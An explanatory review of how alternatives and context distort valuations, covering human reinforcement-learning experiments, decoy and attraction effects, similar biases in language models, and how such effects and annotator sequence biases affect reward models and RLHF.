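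Participants who understood the task better tended to rely more on relative learning, which suggests that carelessness does not explain the transfer mistakes. Those who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs, and how many pairs there were, tended to have a higher ω. ω was also higher when participants saw more information. In the learning phase, it averaged 0.29 in an experiment that showed only the chosen symbol's outcome, and 0.52 in one that also showed the other symbol's outcome on half the trials. Relative learning took time to develop. The absolute model predicted choices better in the first 40 trials of a session, and the relative model predicted them better in the last 40.

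### Range or divisive normalization?

The 2018 experiment showed that people partly rescale rewards to fit the context, but it could not show whether they use divisive or range normalization, because the two rules often predict nearly the same choices when there are only two options. Bavard and Palminteri distinguished between the rules by varying the number of options in eight experiments with 500 people, reported in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*.

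Suppose an option worth 50 points appears beside one worth 14. Under divisive normalization, the 50-point option has a value of 50 / (50 + 14) = 0.78. Under range normalization, its value is (50 − 14) / (50 − 14) = 1. Adding an option worth 32 lowers the divisive value to 50 / 96 = 0.52, but the range value stays at 1 because the lowest and highest values have not changed. The first experiment used four groups of options.

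| Group | Option | Divisive value | Range value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 50 | 50 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 14, 32 and 50 | 50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 14 and 86 | 86 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 14, 50 and 86 | 86 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 14, 50 and 86 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In the transfer test, people chose the best options from trios slightly more often than the best options from pairs. This contradicts the divisive rule, which predicts that people will undervalue the best option of a trio compared with an equally good option from a pair. More flexible versions of the rule also failed to reproduce the choices.

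Range normalization did better. It correctly predicted that people would choose an option worth 50 less often if they had learned about it beside one worth 86. But it assigns the same value to the best option in every group, and people chose the options worth 86 somewhat more often than the best options worth 50. They had kept some information about absolute value, as the hybrid model would suggest.

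People also undervalued the middle option of each trio. Under range normalization, an option worth 32 has a value of 0.5 when the other two are worth 14 and 50, and so does an option worth 50 when the others are worth 14 and 86. But in the transfer test, people chose these middle options hardly more often than the worst ones. Bavard and Palminteri matched this pattern, without explaining it, by raising each range value to a power. The power averaged about 3 across participants, which turns 0.5 into about 0.13.

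A follow-up with 200 people suggests a cause. During the original learning phase, people had almost never chosen the middle options. In the follow-up, the best option of some trios stayed on the screen but was often unavailable, so people chose the middle option on about half or two-thirds of the trials. Its value in the transfer test then rose to about what range normalization predicts. How much people valued an option therefore depended on how often they had chosen it as well as on its place in the range.

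Participants also rated each option's average payoff on a fixed scale from 0 to 100, but these ratings did not recover absolute values. They showed the same distortions as the choices. An option worth 50 was rated high if it had been the best option in its group and low if it had been the middle one.

### Goals and habits

Molinaro and Collins doubt that people rescale rewards at all. They propose that people get an extra internal reward for achieving a goal, in this case picking the best option available. Their formula is

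total reward = ω × goal reward + (1 − ω) × payoff,

where the goal reward is 1 if the person chose the best available option and 0 otherwise. In the 2018 task this is mathematically equivalent to the hybrid model, so that experiment cannot tell the two explanations apart.

In one experiment, fifty people learned about two trios of options, each with options worth 14, 50 and 86. When only two options from a trio were available, the middle option in one trio was paired only with the option worth 14, so choosing it achieved the goal of picking the better option. In the other trio, it was paired only with the option worth 86, so choosing it did not. If people scale values by the range of the whole trio, the two middle options should seem equally good. But in the transfer test, people chose the middle option that had often been the better one on 57 percent of its trials, compared with 36 percent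 for the other. When the two were paired with each other, people chose it 76 percent of the time. They also rated it at 56 points on average, compared with 39 for the other.

Range normalization could still explain the preference if people treated each pair as a separate context. The favored option would then have been at the top of the range in its pair, and the other option at the bottom of the range in its own. To discourage people from treating the pairs separately, Molinaro and Collins ran another version in which the unavailable option and its payoff stayed on the screen, and the preference appeared again. This result weakens the explanation, but people may still have compared only the options they could choose.

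A simpler explanation is habit. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, suggest that people learn absolute values but also become more likely to choose an option each time they choose it. In their model, every option has a repetition score that moves toward 1 when a person chooses that option and toward 0 when they choose something else, regardless of what they win. The person chooses according to the sum of each option's learned value and its repetition score. In the 2018 experiment, people would have chosen the better 10-cent symbol many times and the worse 1-euro symbol rarely, which could produce the reversal without any rescaling.

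Wagner's group tested this with two options that each won 70 percent of the time. During learning, one was paired with a 50 percent option and the other with a much worse one. People chose the 70 percent option more often in the second pair because the better option was easier to identify. When both pairs appeared equally often, 73 percent of 94 people preferred the 70 percent option from the easier pair on their first transfer choice.

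In another version, the harder pair appeared 50 times and the easier pair 30 times, so people chose the best option of the harder pair more often in total. Of 49 people, 71 percent preferred that option. The researchers had also narrowed the gap in the easier pair, from 70 versus 20 percent to 70 versus 40 percent, but this should have weakened the original preference without reversing it. According to Wagner and colleagues, both the goal explanation and a model based on differences within each pair predict a preference for the best option of the easier pair.

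The repetition model also fitted most of the 15 data sets, including Bavard's data from 2018, better than its rivals did. But a model that learns only differences within pairs fitted one of the new tasks best, even though it wrongly predicted that people would be indifferent between the two best options. Molinaro and Collins's model fitted another best.

Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the coin experiment described earlier, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos found distorted value estimates before people had made any choices between the coins, so they had none to repeat. Forced choices are also hard to explain by repetition. In Bavard and Palminteri's follow-up, the trials where the best option was unavailable had raised the value of the middle option, yet Wagner's model fitted the data better when it left out repetition on those trials.

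Which explanation is right matters when we infer what people value from their choices. If people store only rescaled values, the absolute values are partly lost during learning, and no later correction can fully restore them. If people store absolute values but habit also influences their choices, we could in principle estimate the effect of habit from how often they chose each option and subtract it.

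### Language models on the same tasks

Language models can take the same tests in text form. The prompt describes the options as slot machines and lists every payoff so far, and the model chooses a machine. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses the record in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Unlike a human participant, it doesn't need to remember earlier payoffs. It could average the payoffs listed for each machine and choose the machine with the higher average.

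Early tests found that models often did not choose by average payoff when options they had learned about in separate pairs were compared with each other. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, used four pairs of machines with average payoffs of 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. By the end of the learning phase, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better machine of each pair 99 percent of the time. In the transfer test, it tended to prefer machines that had been the better of their pair over machines from other pairs that paid 3 dollars more on average.

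The same researchers followed this with a larger study, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025). They adapted five tasks from human experiments, including those from 2018 and 2023, and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They used two prompts: the first listed only the payoffs, and the second also stated how much more or less one machine had paid than the other in that round. They ran every combination of task, model and prompt 30 times.

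| Prompt | Accuracy in learning phase | Accuracy in transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Payoffs and comparisons | 81.5% | 73.4% |

The model could work out the comparisons from the payoffs, so they added no information. They still helped models choose within the original pairs but made them worse at choosing across pairs, much as extra feedback had done for people. Llama 2 was an exception, with slightly better transfer accuracy when the prompt included comparisons.

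The average drop in transfer accuracy looks small because in many transfer choices the machine with the higher payoff had also been the better one in its original pair. The bias is clearer in the task with payoffs from 15 to 36 dollars. A perfect player would choose the machine with the higher relative value in 62.5 percent of the transfer choices. The models did so in 72 percent with the plain prompt and 93 percent with the comparisons. In a version with only two pairs, GPT-4 chose a machine that paid 21 dollars on average over one that paid 18 in only one of 57 runs.

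A hybrid model described most of these choices well. It scores each payoff by its place in the range of all payoffs so far and by its place in the range of payoffs in that round, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. In *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, Hayes and Touchard (2026) apply a very similar mixture to people and find that individuals differ in how relative their values are.

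Under the formula, even a small weight on the relative score can reverse a small difference in payoff. On the overall scale from 15 to 36, a payoff of 18 scores 0.14 and a payoff of 21 scores 0.29. Within their own pairs, the 18-dollar machine scores 1 and the 21-dollar machine scores 0. If we ignore random variation in the payoffs, the 18-dollar machine scores higher overall when the relative score's weight is above 0.125. To score higher than a machine that pays 33 dollars, it needs a weight above 0.42. The fitted weight, averaged over tasks and models, was 0.11 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with comparisons.

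This bias can appear without training on human preferences. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B before any training to chat or follow instructions. It chose the option with the higher relative value 61 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 91 percent with comparisons. The prompt also changed the model's internal activity. With the plain prompt, the difference in relative value predicted the activity of 3 percent of the units in the final hidden layer, and the difference in absolute value predicted 19 percent. With comparisons, the figures were 72 percent for relative value and 2 percent for absolute value.

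All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the prompts asked for an answer without explanation, which may have affected the results a good deal. In the 2024 study, the bias disappeared when Hayes and colleagues told the models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing. Asking the models to rate their feelings about each machine had little effect on their choices, and the ratings followed relative value.

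The closest evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 language models on risky choices. Reasoning models came close to maximizing expected payoff and behaved similarly whether the prompt stated the odds or listed past outcomes. Conversational models were less rational, and their choices changed a lot between the two formats. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference. Together with the effect of estimating payoffs first, these results suggest that reasoning models might do better on a transfer test.

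However, reasoning does not make a model's valuations consistent in general. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment on four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models frequently chose a safer bet with a modest payoff but put a higher value on a riskier one, and their choices and valuations often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. Models can also ignore plain evidence about rewards. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), language models chose repeatedly among three options whose payoffs never varied, and changing only the options' names moved their performance from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst.

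## How do decoys and other alternatives change what people prefer?

In the transfer tests, people had to learn each option's reward, and the options presented with it distorted what they learned. Alternatives can also affect a choice when every option is fully described, so there is nothing to learn. Consumer researchers have studied this most, usually with products that differ in price and quality.

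### The attraction and compromise effects

Suppose a shop sells two phones. Phone A costs $200 and has a quality rating of 50. Phone B costs $400 and has a rating of 70. Of every 100 customers, 50 buy A and 50 buy B. The shop then adds phone D, which costs $450 and has a rating of 65. D is worse than B on both price and quality, but it isn't clearly worse than A because it has a higher rating.

If sales change to 40 of A, 58 of B and 2 of D, the shop has produced an attraction effect, in which a decoy draws customers toward the option that beats it on every count. The compromise effect can occur without a bad option. Suppose the shop adds phone C instead, at $600 with a rating of 90. C is a sensible purchase for someone who wants the best, but it makes B the middle choice, and B then sells better relative to A. Both effects depend on how the third option compares with the other two on each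 attribute, whereas the distractor experiments described earlier varied its overall value.

A single fixed score for each phone cannot produce either effect. The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists makes each option's chance of being chosen proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. A and B sold equally well at first, so their scores are equal, and under this model they must still sell equally well after D is added, for example 49 of each and 2 of D.

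The model can't explain the attraction effect even if every customer has a separate set of fixed scores. Anyone who buys B when all three phones are on sale must score B above A, and so would have bought B when only A and B were on sale. Adding D can therefore reduce the number of people who buy B, but never increase it. The same is true if people's scores vary at random from day to day, as long as the variation doesn't depend on which phones are on sale.

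Economists use the term regularity for the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) describes it as the weakest consistency requirement for choices that vary at random. It is weaker than IIA, which can fail simply because customers have different tastes. A new option can then change the ratio of A to B even if no customer changes their mind. But if B's share rises from 50 to 58, at least some customers must have changed which of the two they preferred.

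Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which most later studies copy. People choose either between two products, each with an advantage over the other, or among the same two and a decoy that is worse than only one of them. Adding the decoy raised the share of people who chose the product that was better than it. This violated regularity, the axiom that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one. Until then, regularity had been the only standard axiom of rational choice that no experiment had violated.

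### From tables of numbers to text

Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs outside such tables. In 2014 Shane Frederick's group reported that it appeared when numbers described every feature of a product, but typically not when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. Yang and Lynn also had trouble reproducing it that year. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites both studies, and later work by Trendl's group, as reasons to doubt how widely the effect applies. Huber and his coauthors replied that the effect is reliable if researchers keep to the main features of the original design. This is a fair defense of the finding, but it doesn't show that the effect is important.

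Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) committed to their methods before collecting data for *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. They found the effect in all their conditions, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics.

The results may be mixed because a decoy works only if people notice which option is better than it. In earlier experiments with rectangles, a decoy made people choose the similar, better rectangle more often when the three rectangles were in a row, and less often when they formed a triangle. *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect* proposes that the triangular arrangement makes it harder to compare the decoy with the rectangle it resembles.

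If that is right, decoys should matter little for most text. Two answers to a question may differ in accuracy, tone, length and emphasis, none of which comes with a rating, and it is seldom obvious that one answer is better in every way. An important exception is when answers are sampled from the same language model, because they often share most of their content and one may simply add a mistake. An annotator who sees two such answers next to a quite different third sees a decoy as obvious as phone D. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several responses at a time, so they probably met such cases. When an annotator sees only two answers, there is no third to act as a decoy, although earlier items can still influence the choice.

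### Decoys and language models

Developers often use language models as judges in place of people, so it matters whether decoys affect the models too. The early evidence on this is weaker than it first looks.

Itzhak and colleagues gave product choices to GPT-3, from 2020, and several models from 2022 and 2023, comparing versions before and after training to follow instructions. They measured the decoy effect as the share of choices that went to the product the decoy is meant to favor when the decoy was present, minus that product's share without the decoy. They conclude that this training introduces or strengthens humanlike biases, but their results for the decoy effect are mixed.

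| Model | Favored product is the expensive one | Favored product is the cheap one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (T5 after instruction training) | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 |

A model that chose at random would pick the favored product half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. GPT-3 scored almost exactly that, so its successor's higher scores may show only that it no longer chose at random. Flan-T5's scores have opposite signs, as they would if adding any third product pushed the model toward cheaper ones. Only Mistral 7B Instruct shows a large attraction effect that is hard to explain in these ways, and only for expensive products.

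The hiring experiment by Valkanova and Yordanov is more convincing. They asked GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 to choose between job candidates. For a nursing job, one candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decisions and 6 in patient care, and another had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, so it was worse than the first candidate on both. Because the models strongly favored some list positions and option letters, they averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates. The decoy raised the first candidate's chances in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4. When the decoy was instead worse than the second candidate on both, it raised the second candidate's chances. A candidate worse than both of the others had little influence. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

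These tests again used tables of numbers, and neither model is recent. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models with a different kind of context, in which cues came from items earlier in the prompt, and found that they shifted every model's choices. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive, and reasoning step by step sometimes made the effect stronger.

The best test with options in words is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), which studied a 2026 version of Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. In one task, Jev had to decide what a bank's customer was asking for. The researchers compared the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one before and after adding a third label. Every kind of addition moved the odds by more than chance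 variation, and the typical shift was large enough to turn even odds into 55 to 63 percent. But a third label that resembled the wrong one took probability away from it, whereas the attraction effect would have increased its probability. So Jev violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but its errors look more like splitting probability between similar options than favoring an option because of a decoy.

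### A pooled ranking can change when nobody's preference does

In the examples so far, a single person's or model's preferences changed with the options shown. A reward model can violate IIA even when every annotator's preferences are stable, because it must combine them into one score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and red beats green by five to nothing. If we add up the votes each color wins across these comparisons, red has 7, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red comes first. If green is removed, blue comes first with 3 votes to red's 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

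This way of counting is the Borda count, an old voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by the same rule if all pairs are equally common in the data. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, since otherwise a small change in its reward would improve the fit. An option with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. In the color example, the fitted reward puts red 0.31 above blue and predicts that red will beat blue 58 percent of the time, but red actually beats blue 40 percent of the time.

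No set of three scores can match all the win rates in this example, so even the best fit has errors, and those errors depend on which pairs the developers collected. The table gives the best fit for different mixtures of the same five people's votes.

| Red–blue comparisons for each red–green and each blue–green comparison | Red's reward minus blue's |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.19 |
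| Red–blue comparisons only | −0.41 |

If the preferences had followed the Bradley–Terry model, every row would show the same number, given enough data. In Xing's example, described earlier, the fitted ranking also depended on the pairs in the data, but there the annotators overlooked flaws. Here the ranking depends on the pairs even though the five people overlook nothing. The mixture of pairs in a real data set depends on what the model being trained writes and which responses the developers send for comparison, neither of which depends on what people want.

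Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked that the same thing happens in a trained policy. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from the five people and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favorite color. With three colors in the data, standard RLHF produced a policy that almost always answered red, but when the data included only red and blue, the resulting policy almost always answered blue.

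They propose replacing the reward with a maximal lottery. This lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that when one option is drawn from it and another from any other lottery, people on average prefer the first at least as often as the second. When one option beats each of the others by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. A method that approximates this rule chose blue whether or not the data included green. When the preferences formed a cycle, with each color beating one of the others, the method gave each color a probability of about one third, whereas RLHF settled arbitrarily on one color.

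The rankings give a weak reason to choose red. Two people put green between red and blue, with blue last, and nobody puts red last. This suggests that those two mind getting blue more than the other three mind getting red. Unlike a majority vote, the Borda count takes this into account. But the evidence depends on which third color happened to be in the data, so it seems a poor basis for overruling a majority.

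Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the strength of people's preferences matters. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20 percent gain 10. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but comparisons record only that 80 percent of users prefer an answer without it. A majority vote would also leave it out. The researchers prove that without information about who made each comparison, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

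They suggest at least detecting the disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on a data set in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. A model that scored each response near the bottom of its range did so 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

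### Why pairs are safer than longer lists

Near-duplicates cause a related problem. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses someone's favorite pet. Half of people like dogs and half like cats, so they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added to the list, half should still pick "dog", and the cat lovers should divide between "cat" and "feline". A model with fixed scores instead predicts a third for each. Everyone's preferences are stable in this example, and regularity holds because adding "feline" doesn't increase the share of any existing option. IIA fails because "feline" draws choices only from "cat".

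The error becomes serious when annotators pick the best of several responses. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 percent prefer another, and nobody cares about the wording. A query contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular answers split their supporters and get 30 percent each, while the unpopular one gets 40 percent. A reward fitted to these choices then scores the unpopular answer higher by log(4/3), or 0.29. If the query had contained one answer of each kind, the popular one would have scored higher by 0.41.

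Xu and colleagues derive the general condition, which counts only queries that contain both kinds of answer. The learned reward favors the popular kind only if its share of the wins is greater than its share of the places on those lists. With pairs, each kind always has one of the two places, so any majority is enough. With longer lists, the share of places depends on what the language model tends to write. If it writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time, that kind fills 60 percent of the places on mixed lists of three and 66 percent on mixed lists of four. A 60 percent majority would therefore leave the two kinds tied with lists of three and make the reward favor the less popular kind with lists of four. With longer lists, the more often a model already gives the answer most people want, the more likely further training is to steer it away from that answer.

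A published experiment tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. A simulated annotator, also GPT-4, picked an informative answer about 70 percent of the time, however many answers were listed. A reward model trained on pairs chose the preferred answer in about 70 percent of tests. When each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50 percent, and the reward model tended to score the short answers higher. The condition predicts this, since GPT-4 wrote 75 percent of the listed answers but only 70 percent of the chosen ones. The experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, so it shows that the failure can happen in a real reward model but not how common it is.

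Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting a longer query into pairs might help, but warn that this could have its own flaws. Whether it helps depends on what annotators report. Suppose each person names only a favorite, and we count it as beating the other three answers. In the Oppenheimer data, where each query has three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, a vote for a GPT-4 answer gives one win over GPT-3.5, while a vote for the GPT-3.5 answer gives three wins over GPT-4. Every 100 queries then produce 70 wins for GPT-4 and 90 for GPT-3.5, so the reward is still wrong. If people instead rank all the answers, as InstructGPT's labelers did, each person contributes three wins to whichever model they prefer, and the wins split 70 to 30, matching people's preferences.

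Using pairs does not protect every training method. Standard RLHF works with pairs in this example because it shifts the odds between two kinds of answer according to the gap in their rewards, and the number of ways to phrase each kind has no further effect. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum and so also works.

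Inclusive learning tries to make the policy reflect the whole range of people's preferences, and it treats the log-probability of a response as its reward. If people prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40, each phrasing of A ends up 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of B. If there are 10 ways to phrase A and 100 ways to phrase B, their total probabilities are in the ratio 10 × 1.5 to 100, so the policy gives the more popular answer, A, only 13 percent of the time. A long answer can be phrased in many more ways than a short one, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long answers.

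### Letting the score depend on the options

If fixed scores cannot describe how people choose, a natural response is to let an option's score depend on what else is on the list. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, do this with a number u(x, z) for each ordered pair of options, which says how much the presence of z helps or hurts x. The chance of choosing x from a list is then proportional to

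exp(sum of u(x, z) over every other option z on the list).

In the phone example, decoy D has to help B by 0.37 more than it helps A to turn an even split into 58 to 40. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) trains neural networks on the same principle to estimate such influences for options outside the training data.

Seshadri and colleagues used their model to test for IIA in surveys of how people around San Francisco travel to work and to the shops, and decisively rejected it. The model also predicted new trips better than mixtures of fixed-score models, which allow for groups of travelers with different tastes. This suggests that differences in taste did not fully explain the violations of IIA.

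The researchers prove that the numbers u(x, z) cannot be recovered from lists that are all the same length, which is a particular difficulty for RLHF. With pairs alone, nobody ever chooses between A and B with D present, so the data cannot show how D would affect the choice. Pairwise comparisons thus avoid showing annotators decoys, but they also make it impossible to tell how susceptible the annotators are. To find out, developers would have to collect some choices from longer lists.

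They would also have to decide whether the influence is a bias to remove or information to keep. Removing it is easy to justify for phone D, which tells a customer nothing new about A or B. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) traces the reversal to the way a decoy changes the ranks of the other options on each attribute. To see how this might work, suppose a phone gets one point for each phone it beats on price and one for each phone it beats on quality. With only A and B on sale, each gets one point. When D is added, B beats it on both price and quality and A beats it only on price, so B leads A by three points to two. This is the Borda count again, which put red ahead of blue earlier and here favors the more expensive phone. It doesn't explain the compromise effect, because adding C instead of D leaves all three phones with two points each.

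*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) takes the opposite view of decoys. In its model, a dominated option is evidence for the option that beats it. This can be reasonable when people are unsure how to value the options. Someone who knows nothing about phones learns from D that $400 is a good price for a rating of 70. The case is stronger for text. An annotator may be content with two answers about a medicine until a third mentions a dangerous interaction that only one of them covers. Even if the third answer is badly written and ranks last, it should change how the annotator ranks the first two.

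The model Jev is less accurate when it judges each option without the alternatives. Rajput and colleagues asked it a separate yes-or-no question about each option and took the option with the highest probability of "yes". Adding options had almost no effect on the scores, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than when it was given the whole list.

Another reason to prefer a reward model score that doesn't depend on a list of alternatives is that a chatbot's user normally sees only one answer, so it is unclear which list to use. What the annotator learned about the medicine still applies to that single answer, but a decoy's effect does not. Developers could distinguish the two by removing the third answer and asking annotators to compare the original pair again. If the new preference is based on a fact about the medicine, it should last.

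## Are ratings or comparisons the more reliable record of a judgment?

Although annotators rate one answer at a time, each score depends partly on the answers and scores that came before it and on what the annotator takes a 5 to mean. Comparisons cancel many of these errors because they affect both answers alike. But comparisons are less reliable when two answers are about equally good, because an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone can then decide the winner. Which format is more reliable therefore depends on how different the answers are and on whether there is a clear standard to judge them by.

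### How context changes a rating

The largest differences come from how people use the scale. Judges for Microsoft's search engine Bing label web pages on five levels from bad to perfect, scored from 0 to 100. They read tens of pages of guidelines, pass a test and undergo regular audits. Even so, *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) estimated that individual judges' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79. Scores also varied with the time of day, from almost 4 points below average at the worst hour of the night to almost 3 points above it at the best hour of the day. By comparison, two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most.

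Comparing two pages removes errors that affect both equally. A judge who is 20 points harsher than average takes 20 points off both pages, so the better page still wins. The same goes for a judge who is tired or in a bad mood, if the judge sees both pages at about the same time.

Scores also depend on numbers people have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25 percent after the low number and 45 percent after the high one. At Bing, the anchor was the judge's own first label of the session. Later labels were 47 percent more likely than usual to be "perfect" if the first was "perfect", and 9 percent more likely to be "bad" if the first was "bad". Judges saw pages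 in random order, so the first page should not have affected the labels for the rest. The effect wore off after about ten labels.

Two other effects come from the item just before. In assimilation, a score moves toward the previous score. In contrast, it moves away from the quality of the previous item, so that an ordinary answer looks better after a terrible one. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, measured both effects in ratings of faces. They first had 26 people rate the faces in random order, and used each face's average rating as its baseline. Another 25 people, all women, then rated 80 faces twice, one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 8. The researchers fitted this equation to each woman's ratings:

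rating = constant + a × this face's baseline + b × previous rating + c × previous face's baseline.

On average, a was 1.09, b was 0.21 and c was −0.23. A woman who had rated the previous face one point higher therefore rated the current face 0.21 points higher, which is assimilation. If the previous face's baseline was one point higher but she had given it the same rating, she rated the current face 0.23 points lower, which is contrast.

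These two effects almost cancel out. When a face's baseline was one point higher, its rating was about 1.09 points higher, and assimilation then raised the next rating by 1.09 × 0.21, or 0.23 points. Contrast lowered it by about the same amount. A researcher who looked only at whether attractive faces affected the next rating would have found almost no effect. But a woman who overrated one face by a point would still, on average, overrate the next by 0.21 points.

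This may help explain why studies of relevance ratings disagree. Thomas and his coauthors describe one group that found 20 high-quality documents lowered the scores of later ones, and another that found people tended to repeat the label they had just given. Similarity between the items may also matter. Kramer, Jones and Sharma write in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (2013) that similar items tend to produce assimilation, while less similar ones can produce contrast.

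Contrast seems to arise when people look at an item, and assimilation when they choose a score. When Huang and colleagues alternated faces with ringtones, the previous rating still pulled the next one toward it, but the contrast with the preceding item disappeared. However, Kramer and Pustelnik found no such pull in *Sequential effects in facial attractiveness judgments* when people entered a number without seeing a face first. Choosing a number may produce assimilation only when the number expresses a judgment.

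### Sequence effects in annotated text

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found assimilation in ratings of machine translations. Online workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well each translation kept the meaning of a reference text. At least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 translations in the same order. To allow for differences in how workers used the scale, the researchers expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below that worker's average.

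Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed a high-scoring translation than when they followed a low-scoring one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers had seen the translations in the same order and so made similar errors.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a regression that controlled for translation quality, one extra standard deviation in the previous score raised the next score by 0.03 among careful workers, which implies a gap of about 0.07 between translations that follow high and low scores. The regression probably understates the effect, because it measured quality by the average score of workers who had all seen the same order, so the average included their shared error. But the raw gap may partly reflect chance differences in quality. Among workers whose careless ratings the researchers had rejected, the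 regression effect was much larger, at 0.19. Among careful workers, it shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on a scale by then.

Yes-or-no tasks showed the opposite pattern. When workers judged which of two events in a text happened first, they were less likely to give the answer they had just given. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of identical answers to end.

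Because the translation systems appeared in random order, Mathur and colleagues did not expect these errors to change the systems' average scores much. They were more concerned about scores for individual translations, which researchers use to train automatic measures of quality. A reward model trained on ratings would have the same problem because it also learns from scores for individual responses.

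Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, analyzed millions of Yelp and Amazon reviews and found that people rated a business or film lower than their own average after giving a high rating, and higher after giving a low one. The previous rating explained about 2 percent of the variation, and the effect faded over several reviews. But some of the effect may come from how it was measured, because each reviewer's average includes the previous rating. A high previous rating raises that average and makes the current rating look low even if the reviewer has no bias. The distortion is greatest for people with few reviews, and the Yelp reviewers had written about four each.

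### Why ratings and rankings disagree

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing without error, the answer with the higher rating would always win the comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 and separately compared answers in pairs, which they could call equal. The researchers then converted the ratings to comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4. The table shows the results for 500 pairs judged by people.

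| Result implied by ratings | Compared as equal | First answer preferred | Second answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

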